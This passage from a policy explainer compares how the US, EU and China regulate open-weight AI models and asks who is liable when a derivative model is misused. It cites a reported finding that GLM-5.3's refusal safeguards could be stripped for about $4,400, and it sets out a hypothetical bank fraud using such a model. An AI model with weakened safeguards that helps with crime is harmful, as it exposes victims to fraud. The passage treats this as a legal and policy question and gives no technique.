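| Must it tell the government? | No | Yes, within two weeks of reaching the threshold | Only if it offers a public service |
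| Does it need approval? | No | No | In effect, for a public service |
| What must it publish about the model? | Nothing under federal law | A summary of the training data | Nothing for the weights alone |

Of the three, only the EU has rules that deal directly with the danger of publishing such a model. Even there, the developer does most of the testing and judges the results itself. The rules also depend on a threshold of computing power, which is a poor guide to hacking skill. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, and another developer could do the same with a model below the threshold. The Commission could designate that model as risky, but probably only after its release.

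### Who is responsible for a derivative?

Most derivative models that cause trouble do so in ordinary ways. If a shop's chatbot, built on a fine-tuned Qwen model, promises a customer a refund the shop doesn't offer, the shop is the obvious one to hold responsible. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible in 2024 after its chatbot misinformed a passenger, and made the airline pay compensation. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own.

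Responsibility is harder to assign when misuse is deliberate. The House committees report that, for an estimated $4,400, GLM-5.3's safeguards could be weakened until it refused only 3% to 6% of harmful requests, down from about 95% (Bot Mutiny). Suppose someone does this and shares the modified model, a host sells access to it, and a criminal uses it to rob a bank's customers. The criminal is guilty, but the victims may never find out who that is. They would then try to hold the model's developer, the person who weakened the safeguards, or the host responsible.

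The person who removed the safeguards is the next most responsible, but the AI Act barely applies to such people. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change used more than a third of the original's computing power. At $2 per chip-hour, $4,400 buys 2,200 hours, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek used for V3. This rule spares thousands of harmless hobbyists the paperwork, but computing power is again a poor measure of danger.

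California nearly adopted a different rule in 2024. Under a bill called SB 1047, the original developer would have remained responsible for modified versions of its model unless someone else spent more than $10 million and a large amount of computing power on the changes. Opponents argued that this would discourage companies from publishing weights, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In the EU, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, a company that wants to sell a product there using the model takes over the developer's duties. No comparable EU rule applies when someone makes a cheap change that makes a model dangerous.

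Victims could also sue the original developer. MIT and Apache licences disclaim responsibility for damage, but the disclaimer doesn't bind a bank customer who never accepted the licence. In most American states the customer would have to show that the developer was careless and could have foreseen the harm. A developer would have a better defence if it had tested how its model behaves without safeguards. But courts often treat a criminal's own decision as the main cause, and collecting money from a company in China would be difficult.

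The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that a defective product injured them or damaged their property, but not that anyone was careless. A company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as if it had made it. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which protects most hobbyists. It is unclear whether releasing a free model to promote a cloud business counts as commercial activity. The bank's customers would probably get nothing either way, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, and a model that helped someone else commit a crime isn't obviously defective.

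The host is in the best position to prevent harm, because it can see suspicious use and close accounts. It also earns money from the model and usually has assets that a court can reach. The proposed American order would have made hosts liable, but only for Chinese models that someone had compromised. A rule that required every host to monitor for serious misuse, wherever the model came from, would be easier to justify on safety grounds. It would not cover people who run models privately, and it might push some criminals to do so, but running the largest models that way is expensive.
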